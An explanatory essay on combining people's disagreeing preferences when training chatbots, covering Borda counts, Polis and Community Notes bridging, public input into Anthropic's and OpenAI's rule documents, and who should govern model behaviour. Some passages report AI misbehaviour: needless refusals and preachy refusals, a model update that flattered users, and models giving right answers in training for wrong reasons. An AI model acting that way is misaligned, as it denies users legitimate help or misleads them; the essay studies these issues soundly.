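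The Borda count doesn't reliably protect minorities either. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US government aid for low-income students. Training on users' labels teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. The learned order would usually match the order of average benefit if hidden differences between people affected every answer in the same way, apart from independent random variation. Here the effects differ between answers, because information about grants matters a lot to some users and hardly at all to others.

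People may also have a reason to lie. Suppose the 51 expect B to win, so they claim to prefer C to B. The Borda totals become 102 for A, 100 for C and 98 for B, and A wins. If the 49 anticipate this, they can rank C first and B second, which raises C to 149 points. The chatbot then learns to recommend grounding the daughter, although all 100 people actually prefer B to C. Hired annotators have little reason to misreport their rankings, but activists in a public consultation might.

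### Rewarding agreement across groups

Bridging favours what people who usually disagree both support. Polis, an open-source consultation tool that Anthropic has used to gather public input on a constitution, offers a simple example. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's, and the software groups people with similar voting patterns. It then scores each statement:

> group-aware consensus = (agree votes + 1) / (votes + 2), multiplied across all groups

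Suppose the 51 and the 49 form the two groups, and each person approves their top two answers. A scores 52/53 × 1/51, or about 0.02. B scores 52/53 × 50/51, or about 0.96. Because the formula multiplies the groups' scores, strong support in one group can't make up for rejection by the other.

The result depends on what counts as approval and how the software groups people. If people approved only their favourite answer, A and B would both score about 0.02 and there would be no consensus. If the software put all 100 people in one group, A would score 0.51.

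Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, finds agreement without sorting people into groups. Volunteers propose notes to add context to posts, and others rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the central formula for predicting a person's rating of a note:

> predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

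The number μ is a baseline for everyone, i_u is how generous this rater usually is, and f_u × f_n measures how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's slant. The remaining support is i_n, the note's helpfulness score. The program learns all these numbers from the ratings, and the viewpoints it finds on X correspond closely to left and right.

For example, suppose the mother's three answers are notes. The 51 have a viewpoint of +1 and the 49 have a viewpoint of −1, μ + i_u is 0.5 for everyone, and people rate their top two answers 1 and their last choice 0. The formula fits A's ratings with a slant of 0.5 and a helpfulness score of 0, because viewpoint explains all the disagreement. It fits B's ratings with no slant and a helpfulness score of 0.5. X shows a note to the public only if its helpfulness score passes a threshold.

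The real program also pulls its estimates towards zero, so a note needs a fair number of ratings to score well. According to *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026), this makes the program treat a rater with little history as politically neutral. A neutral person's rating has the most effect on a note's score, so new accounts can have more influence than they deserve.

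### Training a model on the bridging signal

Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, propose using these ratings to train a language model to write notes, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a draft, and the reward would be the helpfulness score those ratings would produce. In ordinary RLHF, a draft can earn a high reward by pleasing a large group, but here it would also have to please people who usually disagree with that group.

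Their paper is a research agenda, so the evidence must come from the AI writers that X has admitted since September 2025. The largest is X's own Community Writer, which Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. It drafts notes with two versions of the Grok model, one with extra training on Community Notes data. In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 52% of the notes that reached the public while using 22% of all ratings. Per rating, it produced nearly four times as many public notes as all other human and AI writers combined.

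These figures come from the team that built the system, and they don't isolate the effect of training on the bridging signal. The Community Writer also picks posts where a note is likely to succeed, filters out weak drafts, and deletes notes that are doing badly. Each of these steps would save ratings even if the extra training had no effect.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested an AI note writer that was carefully prompted but not trained on the ratings. It used Grok to find evidence and GPT-5-mini to write the notes. Over three months it published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes. The advantage was almost as large among left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters.

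But only 13.1% of the AI notes reached the public, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. Because of X's rules, the AI writer often started later, and its notes received a median of 22 ratings, while human notes received 51. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes (0.21 to 0.18).

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found a much bigger AI advantage over seven months: 18.0% of AI notes reached the public, compared with 8.9% of human notes. The study compared all notes on the platform, so the AI writers may have benefited from choosing easier posts. A fairer test of the proposal would have the trained and untrained versions of Grok write notes for the same posts.

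### What bridging can miss

Li and colleagues expect simple training on the bridging score to produce a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, and suggest also rewarding notes that try something new. The survey by Halpern and colleagues reports a similar criticism of the Borda count, that it can favour an answer everyone finds acceptable over one that many people love and others hate. But a note can appeal widely without leaving things out. In *Supernotes* (2024), a language model combined several existing notes on a post into one. Participants rated the combined notes as more helpful than the best originals, and higher for context and sources.

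The more serious problem is that people can agree on something false or reject something true. Suppose ten people know that someone who eats no animal products needs a source of vitamin B12, and ninety think this is a myth. If they form two groups, the true statement gets a Polis score of about 0.01. Majority voting would reject it too. But if ninety people know the fact and ten deny it, majority voting accepts it, while the Polis score is still only 0.08. Bridging can give a true statement a low score whenever a group that rejects it is distinct enough to count separately.

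Community Notes sometimes holds back notes that most raters like. According to R Street Institute, the program can block a note with dozens of mostly positive ratings if its support comes mainly from one side. Sometimes the other side simply hasn't rated the note. The notes that bridging does approve seem reliable. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of a set of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, though this doesn't show how many accurate notes never appeared.

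Community Notes can also show nothing when people don't agree, and most proposed notes never appear. But a chatbot has to give the mother some reply. If no answer gets support from both sides, the developer needs another rule, even if it is only to tell her that people disagree.

### Keeping the disagreement

Some methods keep a record of who disagrees instead of reducing everyone's labels to one score at the start. Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, trains a program to predict how each annotator would judge an item. The developer then decides what kinds of people should sit on a jury, and the program combines the jurors' predicted verdicts.

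A jury for the mother's question might have twelve seats. If seven go to people who prefer A and five to people who prefer B, A wins a majority vote, and if the numbers are reversed, B wins. Everyone can see how the seats are allocated and argue about it, even if the allocation looks arbitrary, whereas training a reward model on mixed labels hides this choice. The developer could reserve seats for teenagers, or for people from an affected community. However, the jurors' votes are only predictions, which are likely to be least accurate for people from groups that supplied few labels, and the result still doesn't reflect the losing jurors' preferences.

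Siththaranjan and colleagues keep disagreement in another way, with a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. The developer can then choose answers that do well even near the bottom of the range. They tested this on Anthropic data in which some labels rewarded helpfulness and others harmlessness, with nothing in the reward model's input to show which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time, while the cautious version did so 13.4% of the time. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. For the mother, the same caution would probably favour B, since 49 people put A last. If developers applied it everywhere, a few strong objectors could rule out almost anything.

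A developer can also train several reward models. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose that, for any pair of answers, the weighted share of reward models that prefer one should match the share of people who prefer it. Two models are enough to match the 100 people's split on every pair. One ranks the answers A, B, C and has a weight of 0.51, and the other ranks them B, C, A and has a weight of 0.49.

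Finding a perfect set of reward models is computationally very hard in general, but a small set can come close. The number of models needed to keep the average squared error at or below ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. In experiments, the sets matched people's split preferences better than the best possible single reward model could.

The method works without tracking who gave each label, which helps with privacy but loses information. Suppose people split evenly on every pair of answers. Half might rank the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, which makes B everyone's second choice. Or half might rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, which makes B the favourite of one half and the last choice of the other. The labels look the same in both cases. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each annotator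 instead of one can be enough to recover the mix of views.

The developer can train a separate chatbot with each reward model, but then has to decide which one answers the mother. She could see both answers side by side, or a single reply that combines them. The system could also pick a chatbot at random according to the weights. This would preserve variety across many users, but she might get opposite advice if she asked twice. Or the developer could offer several defaults and let her choose the one closest to her own views.

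Several defaults can work well when people mainly want answers for themselves. A religious user and a secular one can each get the comfort they want after a death, without either outvoting the other. But according to the survey, personalised answers may narrow what people hear and strengthen the views they already hold. If the mother picks a chatbot that backs parents' authority and her daughter picks one that backs teenagers' independence, both may become more certain that they are right. The daughter also has to live with advice from a chatbot she didn't choose. The 2025 paper recommends keeping the number of defaults small and removing extreme ones. This limits the division, but a small group with unusual values could then lose its default.

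### What the theorems leave open

In social choice theory, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can always meet three modest conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking should too. The order of two options shouldn't depend on what people think of a third. No single person should always get their way. The Borda count fails the second condition in the example, where including C moves B above A.

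Majority comparison has a different problem, which is that it may produce no winner. If a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then each person's ranking is consistent, but two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A method called a maximal lottery handles this by choosing among the three at random with equal chances. But when one answer beats every other, as A does with the 51 and the 49, the lottery always chooses it, so the 49 get no more than they would under ordinary majority voting.

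Maximal lotteries have a strong worst-case guarantee. Suppose a developer wants the highest average benefit across people but has only anonymous comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry formula. When people choose their preferred answer fairly reliably, no method can do much better than a maximal lottery in the worst case, and the worst case for standard reward learning is at least about twice as bad. This is a good reason to use maximal lotteries if average benefit is the goal and the worst case is the main worry. The guarantee doesn't show that A is better than B for the mother, or that average benefit should matter more than sparing 49 people their last choice.

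Developers also have to judge what kind of disagreement they face. On factual questions, such as whether someone needs vitamin B12, a model should follow the evidence even if a large group objects. Bridging makes more sense when everyone will receive the same reply to a contested question, and separate defaults make more sense for matters of taste or private belief. The mother's question doesn't fit neatly into one category because it concerns her beliefs, her daughter's interests and some facts about nutrition.

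*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites the point that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce a vast range of answers. A developer can therefore have the model write a new answer, D, which keeps the household rule for now but asks the mother to hear her daughter's reasons and set a date to reconsider it. The 51 and the 49 might both prefer D to what they had before, and the developer can find out by asking them to rank the answers again.

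## How does public input get into the rules a model is trained on?

Public input gets into a model's rules through company staff, who choose the questions, sort the replies and write the final wording. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model on rules that came mostly from the public, and that model behaved slightly differently from one trained on the company's own rules. OpenAI reworded parts of its Model Spec after a survey but rejected or postponed other changes that many participants wanted.

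### Rules from a thousand Americans

In 2023, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that promotes public participation in technology, to collect rules from American adults. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reproduces the invitation, "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), participants used Polis, a consultation tool that scores statements by their support across opposing groups. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The paper reports 1,002 participants, although the two opinion groups in its results add up to 1,094.

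Turning these votes into a constitution took a series of editorial decisions:

| Step | What the researchers decided |
|---|---|
| Recruiting | Match US adults on age, gender, income and region, but not race, which the survey company couldn't track. Leave out people unfamiliar with generative AI. |
| Starting the vote | Write 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. |
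| Moderating | Remove duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, offensive, unclear or irrelevant, and reword some others. This left 275. |
| Selecting | Take the statements with the most support across both opinion groups, and stop at 95 distinct ideas. |
| Merging | Combine similar statements so that no idea counts twice. |
| Rewording | Turn each statement into an instruction for choosing between two answers. |
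| Weighting | Give every principle equal weight, however strongly people felt about it. |

Huang and colleagues tried to limit their own influence. They set the moderation criteria in advance, and two or three people separately split and merged the statements before agreeing on a version. They wrote example statements because participants in earlier trials had been confused without them. Some of these decisions still affected what the public could ask for.

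One statement they removed as irrelevant was that the AI should report illegal activity. The 2023 model could not report anything, so training it on this rule would have been pointless. But whether an AI should report illegal activity is a question about values, and it has become a practical one now that chatbots can send emails and use other software. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out whistleblowing by its models. Anthropic could have kept the public's votes on the question for when it had a model that could act on them.

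The researchers chose the cut-off of 95 ideas to match the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, not to require a particular level of support. They wanted the two documents to be similar in length so that their usual training method would work and the comparison would be fair. This put the lowest passing score at 0.723. The score multiplies the levels of agreement in the two groups, so a statement that 85% of each group supported would score 0.7225 and just miss. If Anthropic's existing constitution had been longer, more of the public's statements would have been included.

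Rewording could also change a statement's meaning. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Someone who wants a respectful chatbot may not want the most respectful answer, especially if a blunter one would better help a mother see her daughter's side.

Merging similar statements removed repetition, but also information about how often people submitted each idea. Constitutional training draws principles at random, so an idea that appears six times has six times the influence of one that appears once. Anthropic's constitution used the word "harmless" six times. The researchers thought it fairer to count each of the public's ideas once, since several people may have submitted the same one independently. A developer who wanted to give popular ideas more influence could have weighted them by their votes instead.

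The two largest omissions came earlier, when participants voted on the statements without discussing them with one another or seeing examples of how a model might behave under them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge both omissions and recommend correcting them in future work. They found little polarisation, with a typical statement splitting people roughly 87 to 13 if nobody passed. But people could all vote for a respectful chatbot and still disagree about how it should answer the mother.

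### What the public's constitution changed

About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's constitution put more emphasis on impartiality, on answers that are easy to understand, and on the needs of people with disabilities. Its principles more often described what the model should do, rather than what it should avoid, than Anthropic's did.

The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. Everything else was the same, including the original training text, the human labels for helpfulness and the prompts. This makes the experiment unusually informative, since a difference between the models should come from the difference between the documents. Both had the same design as Claude Instant 1.2, a small commercial model that served as a reference point with a score of zero on the two Elo ratings below:

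| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo from human raters | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, Elo from human raters | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

Changing the constitution didn't make the model noticeably less capable or less helpful. Raters found the model with Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless, which was the only detectable difference in their ratings and only just statistically significant. Its 22-point lead means it would win about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues describe the models as equivalent, which is reasonable for most purposes.

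The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine dimensions of BBQ, a test of social bias. Its questions about people leave out information needed to answer them, to check whether the model falls back on stereotypes. The improvement was comparatively large for disability. This fits the public's principle about disabled people, but the emphasis on impartiality could also explain it. A model that has learned not to take sides may decline to guess more often and so score well on BBQ, but it could still write the kind of patronising story that disabled participants recognised in the focus groups.

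On OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers with American opinion surveys, the two models were equally balanced between conservatives and liberals. But the model with the public's constitution matched every political group's answers less closely, by two to three percentage points. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. People had asked for an impartial chatbot, so a model that followed their rules would give answers less like their own. Matching survey answers is therefore a poor measure of whether a model has adopted the public's rules.

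On factual controversies, the same model was more willing to answer. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer. When they asked whether murder should be legal, the first model said it couldn't recommend legalizing it, and the second declined to discuss the idea. Two of the researchers wrote such prompts to bring out differences, so these examples don't show how often the models differ in ordinary use.

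Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. Hired raters, rather than the participants who had supplied the rules, compared the models.

### From disagreement to a proposed rule

OpenAI avoided some of the problems with general statements by asking people about particular answers. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the study, which also produced the CoVal criteria. Participants ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices without reading the Model Spec. The researchers designed three of the answers to cover different realistic opinions about how to respond and took the fourth from GPT-4o.

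OpenAI then gave the Spec to a reasoning model, which it called the Model Spec Ranker, and told it to rank the same answers by how well they followed the Spec. With GPT-5 Thinking in this role, people agreed with the rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and on admitting uncertainty. It was lower on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

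The 80% figure measures how often the ranker agreed with people when it used the Spec, not how much of the Spec people agreed with. OpenAI had already trained the ranker on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training. The researchers could measure this by having the same model rank the answers without the Spec. If it still agreed with people nearly 80% of the time, the Spec would be contributing very little. The Spec can also support several different rankings, and OpenAI gives the example of a line telling the model to generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum.

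The researchers tried two ways of using disagreements to reword the Spec. In the automated method, they gave a reasoning model cases where people and the ranker disagreed, along with people's reasons, and the model proposed changes. The ranker then ranked the answers again using the revised text, and the researchers selected proposals that brought its rankings closer to people's.

Suppose most people choose answer A for the mother, but the ranker chooses B because it interprets a line about respecting the user's wishes as meaning it should back the parent. The reasoning model might propose adding a line that an assistant should also help users understand other people's reasons. If the ranker then chooses A, and the new line doesn't cause more disagreements elsewhere, the proposal goes forward.

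This method can process far more responses than a person could read, but it adapts the wording to one ranker. A different model might interpret the new line differently, and OpenAI says results can change with the model. The researchers gave the reasoning model conversations in a large batch to find broad patterns, and one at a time to find subtler problems. The two versions produced many of the same proposals.

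In the other method, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. A reasoning model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported each change, contradicted it or didn't address it. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this point. But a researcher can read only a limited number of responses, and may find support for ideas they already had.

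Neither method included showing the final proposals to participants, and OpenAI acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they intended. OpenAI could check this by showing participants the old wording, the new wording and an answer that follows each, then asking which comes closest to what they meant. This would cost little compared with the original survey.

### What reached the Model Spec

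OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals, weighing them against safety policy, changes already under way, and risks that people wouldn't notice when judging one answer at a time. The Spec gives each rule a level of authority, and neither developers nor users can override rules at the highest levels. OpenAI was less willing to change rules with greater authority.

The clearest example of an adopted change concerns political writing. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the study, the earlier text allowed general persuasive content unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or group. The revision made clear that this covers writing for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party. The October 2025 Model Spec includes that wording and an example in which the model should write a persuasive speech for a candidate. Because the revision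 clarified an existing permission, it may have changed the text more than the model's behaviour.

Many participants also wanted to allow political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale manipulation. In the October Spec, the ban has the highest level of authority. In one example, a father of two asks the chatbot to change his mind about a candidate. The chatbot may give him information relevant to his interests and general arguments for the other side, but it may not tailor persuasion to him, because anyone could pretend to be the person they want to manipulate.

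OpenAI has a good argument, because a participant who reads one useful reply to one father isn't thinking about a campaign that sends a different letter to every voter. But if a company can set aside any result because participants didn't consider some risk, the survey has little influence on its decisions. OpenAI accepts that participants need more context and time for questions like this, so it could explain the risk, let people discuss it, and ask them again.

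A large share of participants supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already intended to allow it eventually, but postponed the change to develop safeguards. That October, chief executive Sam Altman said ChatGPT would allow it, and responded to critics by saying that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The Spec published later that month still limited erotica to special circumstances, such as medical or educational use.

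By March 2026, OpenAI was pulling back from its erotica feature, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026). The feature had technical problems in testing, including trouble removing references to incest and bestiality, and the company had started to focus on business customers. The participants' support didn't determine whether the feature appeared. OpenAI also points out that the participants had judged sexual content without having to weigh children's safety or emotional dependence on a chatbot.

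OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credits the study with several improvements in the Spec update of 12 September 2025, but doesn't identify all of them. Earlier pilot studies with about 1,000 people had also informed some changes, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025). The release notes on later updates, which cover emotional reliance on chatbots, users under 18 and questions based on false claims, don't mention the study. OpenAI may have used public feedback in those updates too, but a participant couldn't tell from the notes.

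### A constitution written by staff

Anthropic's staff wrote its January 2026 constitution with comments from more than a dozen outsiders, rather than assembling it from public votes. The commenters had an advantage over the 2023 Polis participants, who voted on one sentence at a time. Someone who reads a full draft can notice that two passages conflict, or that an attractive principle would lead to bad advice in a case the writers hadn't considered.

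The 2023 method left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. A principle about respecting a user's choices and one about protecting children could lead to different answers to the mother. Huang and colleagues say decisions about such trade-offs need much more human input. Unlike people voting on separate sentences, a small group writing together can make those decisions and explain them.

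However, a dozen comments can't show how many people share an objection. If the company chooses the commenters, they may also have similar backgrounds and assumptions. The earlier experiment at least recorded how many members of each opinion group supported each statement, so an outsider could dispute a decision to leave a statement out.

OpenAI's drafting process is also mainly internal, but it involves a wider group of staff. According to OpenAI, anyone at the company can comment on the Spec or propose a change, and dozens of people have written parts of it. Staff from research, product, safety, legal and other departments approve the final text. The company says that writing down a trade-off precisely often makes agreement possible. Precise wording could also help the public, who could compare two versions of a disputed paragraph and the answers each would produce, instead of voting on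 whether a chatbot should be respectful. This would not settle whether the company should keep the right to reject their choice.

### Recording decisions on cases

People could also judge whether a model's behaviour is appropriate in specific situations and leave the general rule until later. Huang and colleagues recommend exploring this approach. A collection of such judgments is called a case repository. When a new question arrives, a model could find the most similar case and assess whether the differences justify a different answer.

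The October 2025 Spec, for example, includes a case in which a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real. A strict rule about honesty would favour a flat no. OpenAI instead prefers a reply that some people believe in her and that what matters is the feeling of finding a surprise in the morning, because the user might be a child, or a parent with a child listening. The example shows how far OpenAI wants the model to depart from strict honesty. Stating this as a rule would take several sentences and might still be unclear.

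Cases can also separate situations that a general rule treats alike. Suppose people decide that the mother should hear her daughter out and ask her to stop insulting the family. Then a father writes that his daughter has given up meat but is also skipping meals and hiding how little she eats. The rule "Help people talk" would apply to both conversations, but someone comparing the cases would notice the possible danger to the second girl's health and might put a visit to the doctor first.

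But a case with only a verdict, like a preference label, leaves out people's reasons, so it doesn't show a model which new cases the decision should cover. People who agree about the daughter may disagree about a son who says he will eat only meat. Court judgments usually include reasons to help show which later cases they cover.

OpenAI makes a related comparison with constitutional law in its 2026 account of the Spec. A written constitution can't anticipate every case, so legal systems also need rulings and clarifications. But changes to published rules have to be explicit, while a large collection of cases can change direction gradually, without any announcement, as new decisions depart a little from old ones. The collection is also harder to revise, because a company can edit one sentence about parental authority but might have to review hundreds of decided cases to find the ones that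 depended on it.

OpenAI attaches a few short examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers to many of its rules, choosing cases close to a rule's boundary. Its staff wrote these examples, but the public could decide which answers are acceptable in some of them. The CoVal data already contain people's judgments on hundreds of prompts. OpenAI used these judgments mainly to infer changes to general rules, but some might be more useful as examples, with the participants' reasons attached.

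### Does changing the text change the model?

Public input into a document matters little if the document doesn't affect the model's behavior. The 2023 experiment is still the strongest evidence that the text can affect behavior, because its two models differed only in their constitutions. But it tested replacing a whole document, whereas most companies revise a few paragraphs at a time.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely commercial models follow published rules. The researchers took 46 statements from OpenAI's Spec, 49 from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, and 23 from the rules for Sparrow, an earlier chatbot from Google's DeepMind. GPT-4.1 wrote prompts to test each statement, and the researchers kept 20 per statement, or 2,360 prompts. They gave these to 16 models from six companies, and other models judged whether each answer complied.

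Their main test measured how often a company's model followed the company's own rules, as judged by the company's own model. This is a low bar, because a model that misunderstands a rule may misunderstand it the same way when judging its own answers. Anthropic's models complied 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. The researchers chose prompts to produce a mix of good and bad answers, so these figures don't show how often the models comply in everyday use. The companies' scores are also based on different sets of rules, and the rules used for Google date from 2022, before the tested models existed.

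A model can comply with a document that played no part in its training, so compliance doesn't prove that the document influenced the model. Claude models followed OpenAI's Spec better overall than OpenAI's own models did. Many of the rules describe behavior that any developer would want, such as being honest and avoiding harm.

OpenAI's rule on the style of refusals provides better evidence because it is unusual. The Spec at the time called for refusals of about one sentence, with a brief apology and no lecture. GPT models followed this rule. Most others did poorly, and Claude models often wrote long refusals with comments the judges considered preachy. The difference suggests that OpenAI had trained its models towards this style, though the rule may also describe a habit they already had. OpenAI says the Spec partly describes current behaviour, and that when the two conflict, it may change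 either the model or the text.

The judges sometimes followed a rule too literally. One statement required the model to help prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and say it lacked expertise. The judges marked an answer explaining how to perform CPR as a violation, although CPR might have saved someone's life. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the statement. Using the same judgments as a training reward could teach a model to offer a disclaimer when someone needs instructions.

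OpenAI reports that its models have become more compliant over time on its newer Model Spec Evals. It believes most of this improvement is real, though a small part comes from judging older models by rules that didn't exist when OpenAI trained them. An outside check would still be valuable because OpenAI wrote the rules, built the models and designed the test.

OpenAI also gives several reasons why a model may not follow a new rule. The Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of current models, so they may not have been trained to follow the rule yet. Training can't cover every situation, and a model may learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new conversation. Training can also make a model less likely to follow a written rule. Ahmed and colleagues cite the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users, which contradicted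 the Spec OpenAI had already published.

A company could measure the effect of a public proposal by training two copies of a model, one with the old paragraph and one with the new, and comparing them only on prompts where the two paragraphs require different answers. OpenAI's September 2025 update would have been a good opportunity to do this. Besides the edits based on public input, it replaced the rule calling for short refusals, which GPT models had followed well, with what OpenAI calls safe completion, in which the model gives whatever help it safely can. If the new wording works, later GPT models should fail a test of the old refusal rule.

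## Who should have the final say over how a model behaves?

Different people should have the final say over different questions. Developers have the best claim to decide on technical faults and emergencies, experts on matters of fact, users on matters of taste, and the public on contested defaults that affect people who never chose them. AI companies now decide almost all of this themselves, and the public only advises them.

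### What a person's judgment counts for

Answer C tells the mother to ground her daughter until she drops the subject. Suppose a company thinks this answer is harmful, but most of the people it asks disagree. Coyne argues that whether the company may overrule them depends on the role it gave them.

They may be extending the company's own judgment to cases its staff have no time for. They may be supplying evidence, either about harm itself or about what the community thinks. Or they may hold authority, which means the company should act on their verdict because of who they are, even if it doubts that they are right. Each role calls for a different procedure:

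| Role | Who should judge | What to ask | How to check the answers | May the company overrule them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the company would | "Does this fit company policy?" | Compare them with staff members' own labels | Yes, whenever it disagrees |
| Evidence about harm | People who know the effects, such as counsellors or teenagers | "Given what you know, would this harm the daughter?" | See whether informed people agree | Only if it has better evidence |
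| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample | "Would most people call this harmful?" | Check the sample, and expect disagreement | It may act differently, but can't claim public support |
| Authority | A random, representative group | "Should the chatbot be able to give this answer?" | Don't test for agreement with staff or with one another | No, unless the verdict isn't a reasonable view of harm at all |

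The role of the people giving feedback also affects how to combine their answers. If they are extending the company's judgment, a 60–40 split is mostly noise, and a majority vote will do. If they are giving evidence about public opinion, the split is what the company wants to measure. If they hold authority, the company needs a fair rule for settling the disagreement.

Companies often mix these roles. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT annotators partly because they agreed with its researchers, which makes sense if their role is extension. But a company that screens out people who disagree with it can't fairly present the remaining judgments as the public's decision. Coyne warns that this could become "responsibility laundering", in which a company seems to hand over responsibility for its model's harms while keeping most of the control.

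A lone annotator has no authority over a company. Coyne thinks a group can gain that authority if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the company consents. Anthropic's 2023 experiment only partly met the first condition, because it left out people unfamiliar with generative AI. It didn't meet the second, because Anthropic's researchers kept control of the final text.

The first condition isn't enough, because pollsters question representative samples and nobody has to obey the results. The second needs strengthening, because if a company can withdraw its consent as soon as it dislikes a verdict, the group is only advising. Coyne replies that organisations can create independent bodies, as governments do with some agencies. That works when the organisation can't easily abolish or ignore the body. Consent also isn't the only source of authority, since a legislature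 can bind a company that objects.

### The case for the developer

Someone has to be accountable for what a model does. If a company follows a panel's verdict and a teenager comes to harm, the company can blame the panel, which has probably disbanded. Coyne counts this as a reason to leave decisions with developers. On matters of style, such as whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, he also gives fairly strong weight to developers' interest in how their own product talks to people.

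Developers can also see risks that participants can't, such as the large-scale manipulation that OpenAI feared from personalised political persuasion. Sharing the details of a technical fault with an assembly could create risks, according to *What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide*, a forum post by a supporter of citizens' assemblies. Assemblies are slow, and some faults need fixing the same day.

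A small team can also make the parts of a document fit together. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, point out that OpenAI's Model Spec permits some white lies, while Claude's constitution almost entirely forbids them. Either policy can work as part of a wider view of honesty, but a public that voted on one sentence at a time might approve both, though they conflict. When companies write separate documents, one company's mistake is less likely to end up in every chatbot.

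These are good reasons for developers to run the process and act quickly, but they don't show that a company knows better than anyone else what parents owe their children. A company can also change its mind when money is at stake. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called advertising a last resort in 2024. OpenAI announced plans for personalised ads in January 2026. A piece in Reason (2026) makes the similar point that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces Claude's constitution, and can rewrite it.

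Abiri's main example is military use. Anthropic told *Time* that models for the US military wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution. In February 2026, the Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic relied on its contract, rather than the constitution, to refuse uses in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department then labelled the company a supply chain risk. Abiri concludes that such questions belong to legislatures, treaties and democratic publics, not to one chief executive. But in this case the company wanted the limits and a department of an elected government wanted to remove them, so moving power from companies to the state doesn't guarantee that the public will get the limits it wants.

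### What experts can settle

Coyne would have developers ask people with relevant knowledge whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a medicine, and treat their answers as evidence. A representative sample would add little. Rose (2026) proposes a similar division of labour in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, with the public setting values and priorities and experts working out how to implement them. He cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to set limits on AI.

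Deciding who should have the final say is difficult because many questions involve both facts and values. A doctor can estimate how dangerous a dose is, but whether a chatbot should tell an anonymous adult who might be suicidal also depends on how much freedom to trade for safety. Coyne's political example is the 2020 US presidential election. Who won is a matter of fact, but he thinks the public should decide whether a chatbot says who won or declines to discuss it.

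Experts can also steer a decision without voting on it. In *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, Frazier and Reddie (2026) suggest that experts prepare the facts and competing arguments on technical subjects for a panel of ordinary people, who then judge. They admit that on something as specialised as how much capital a regional bank should hold, people will tend to follow the most persuasive expert explanation. The people who write the briefing might therefore have much of the final say in practice, even though the decision formally belongs to the panel.

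### Why defaults concern the public

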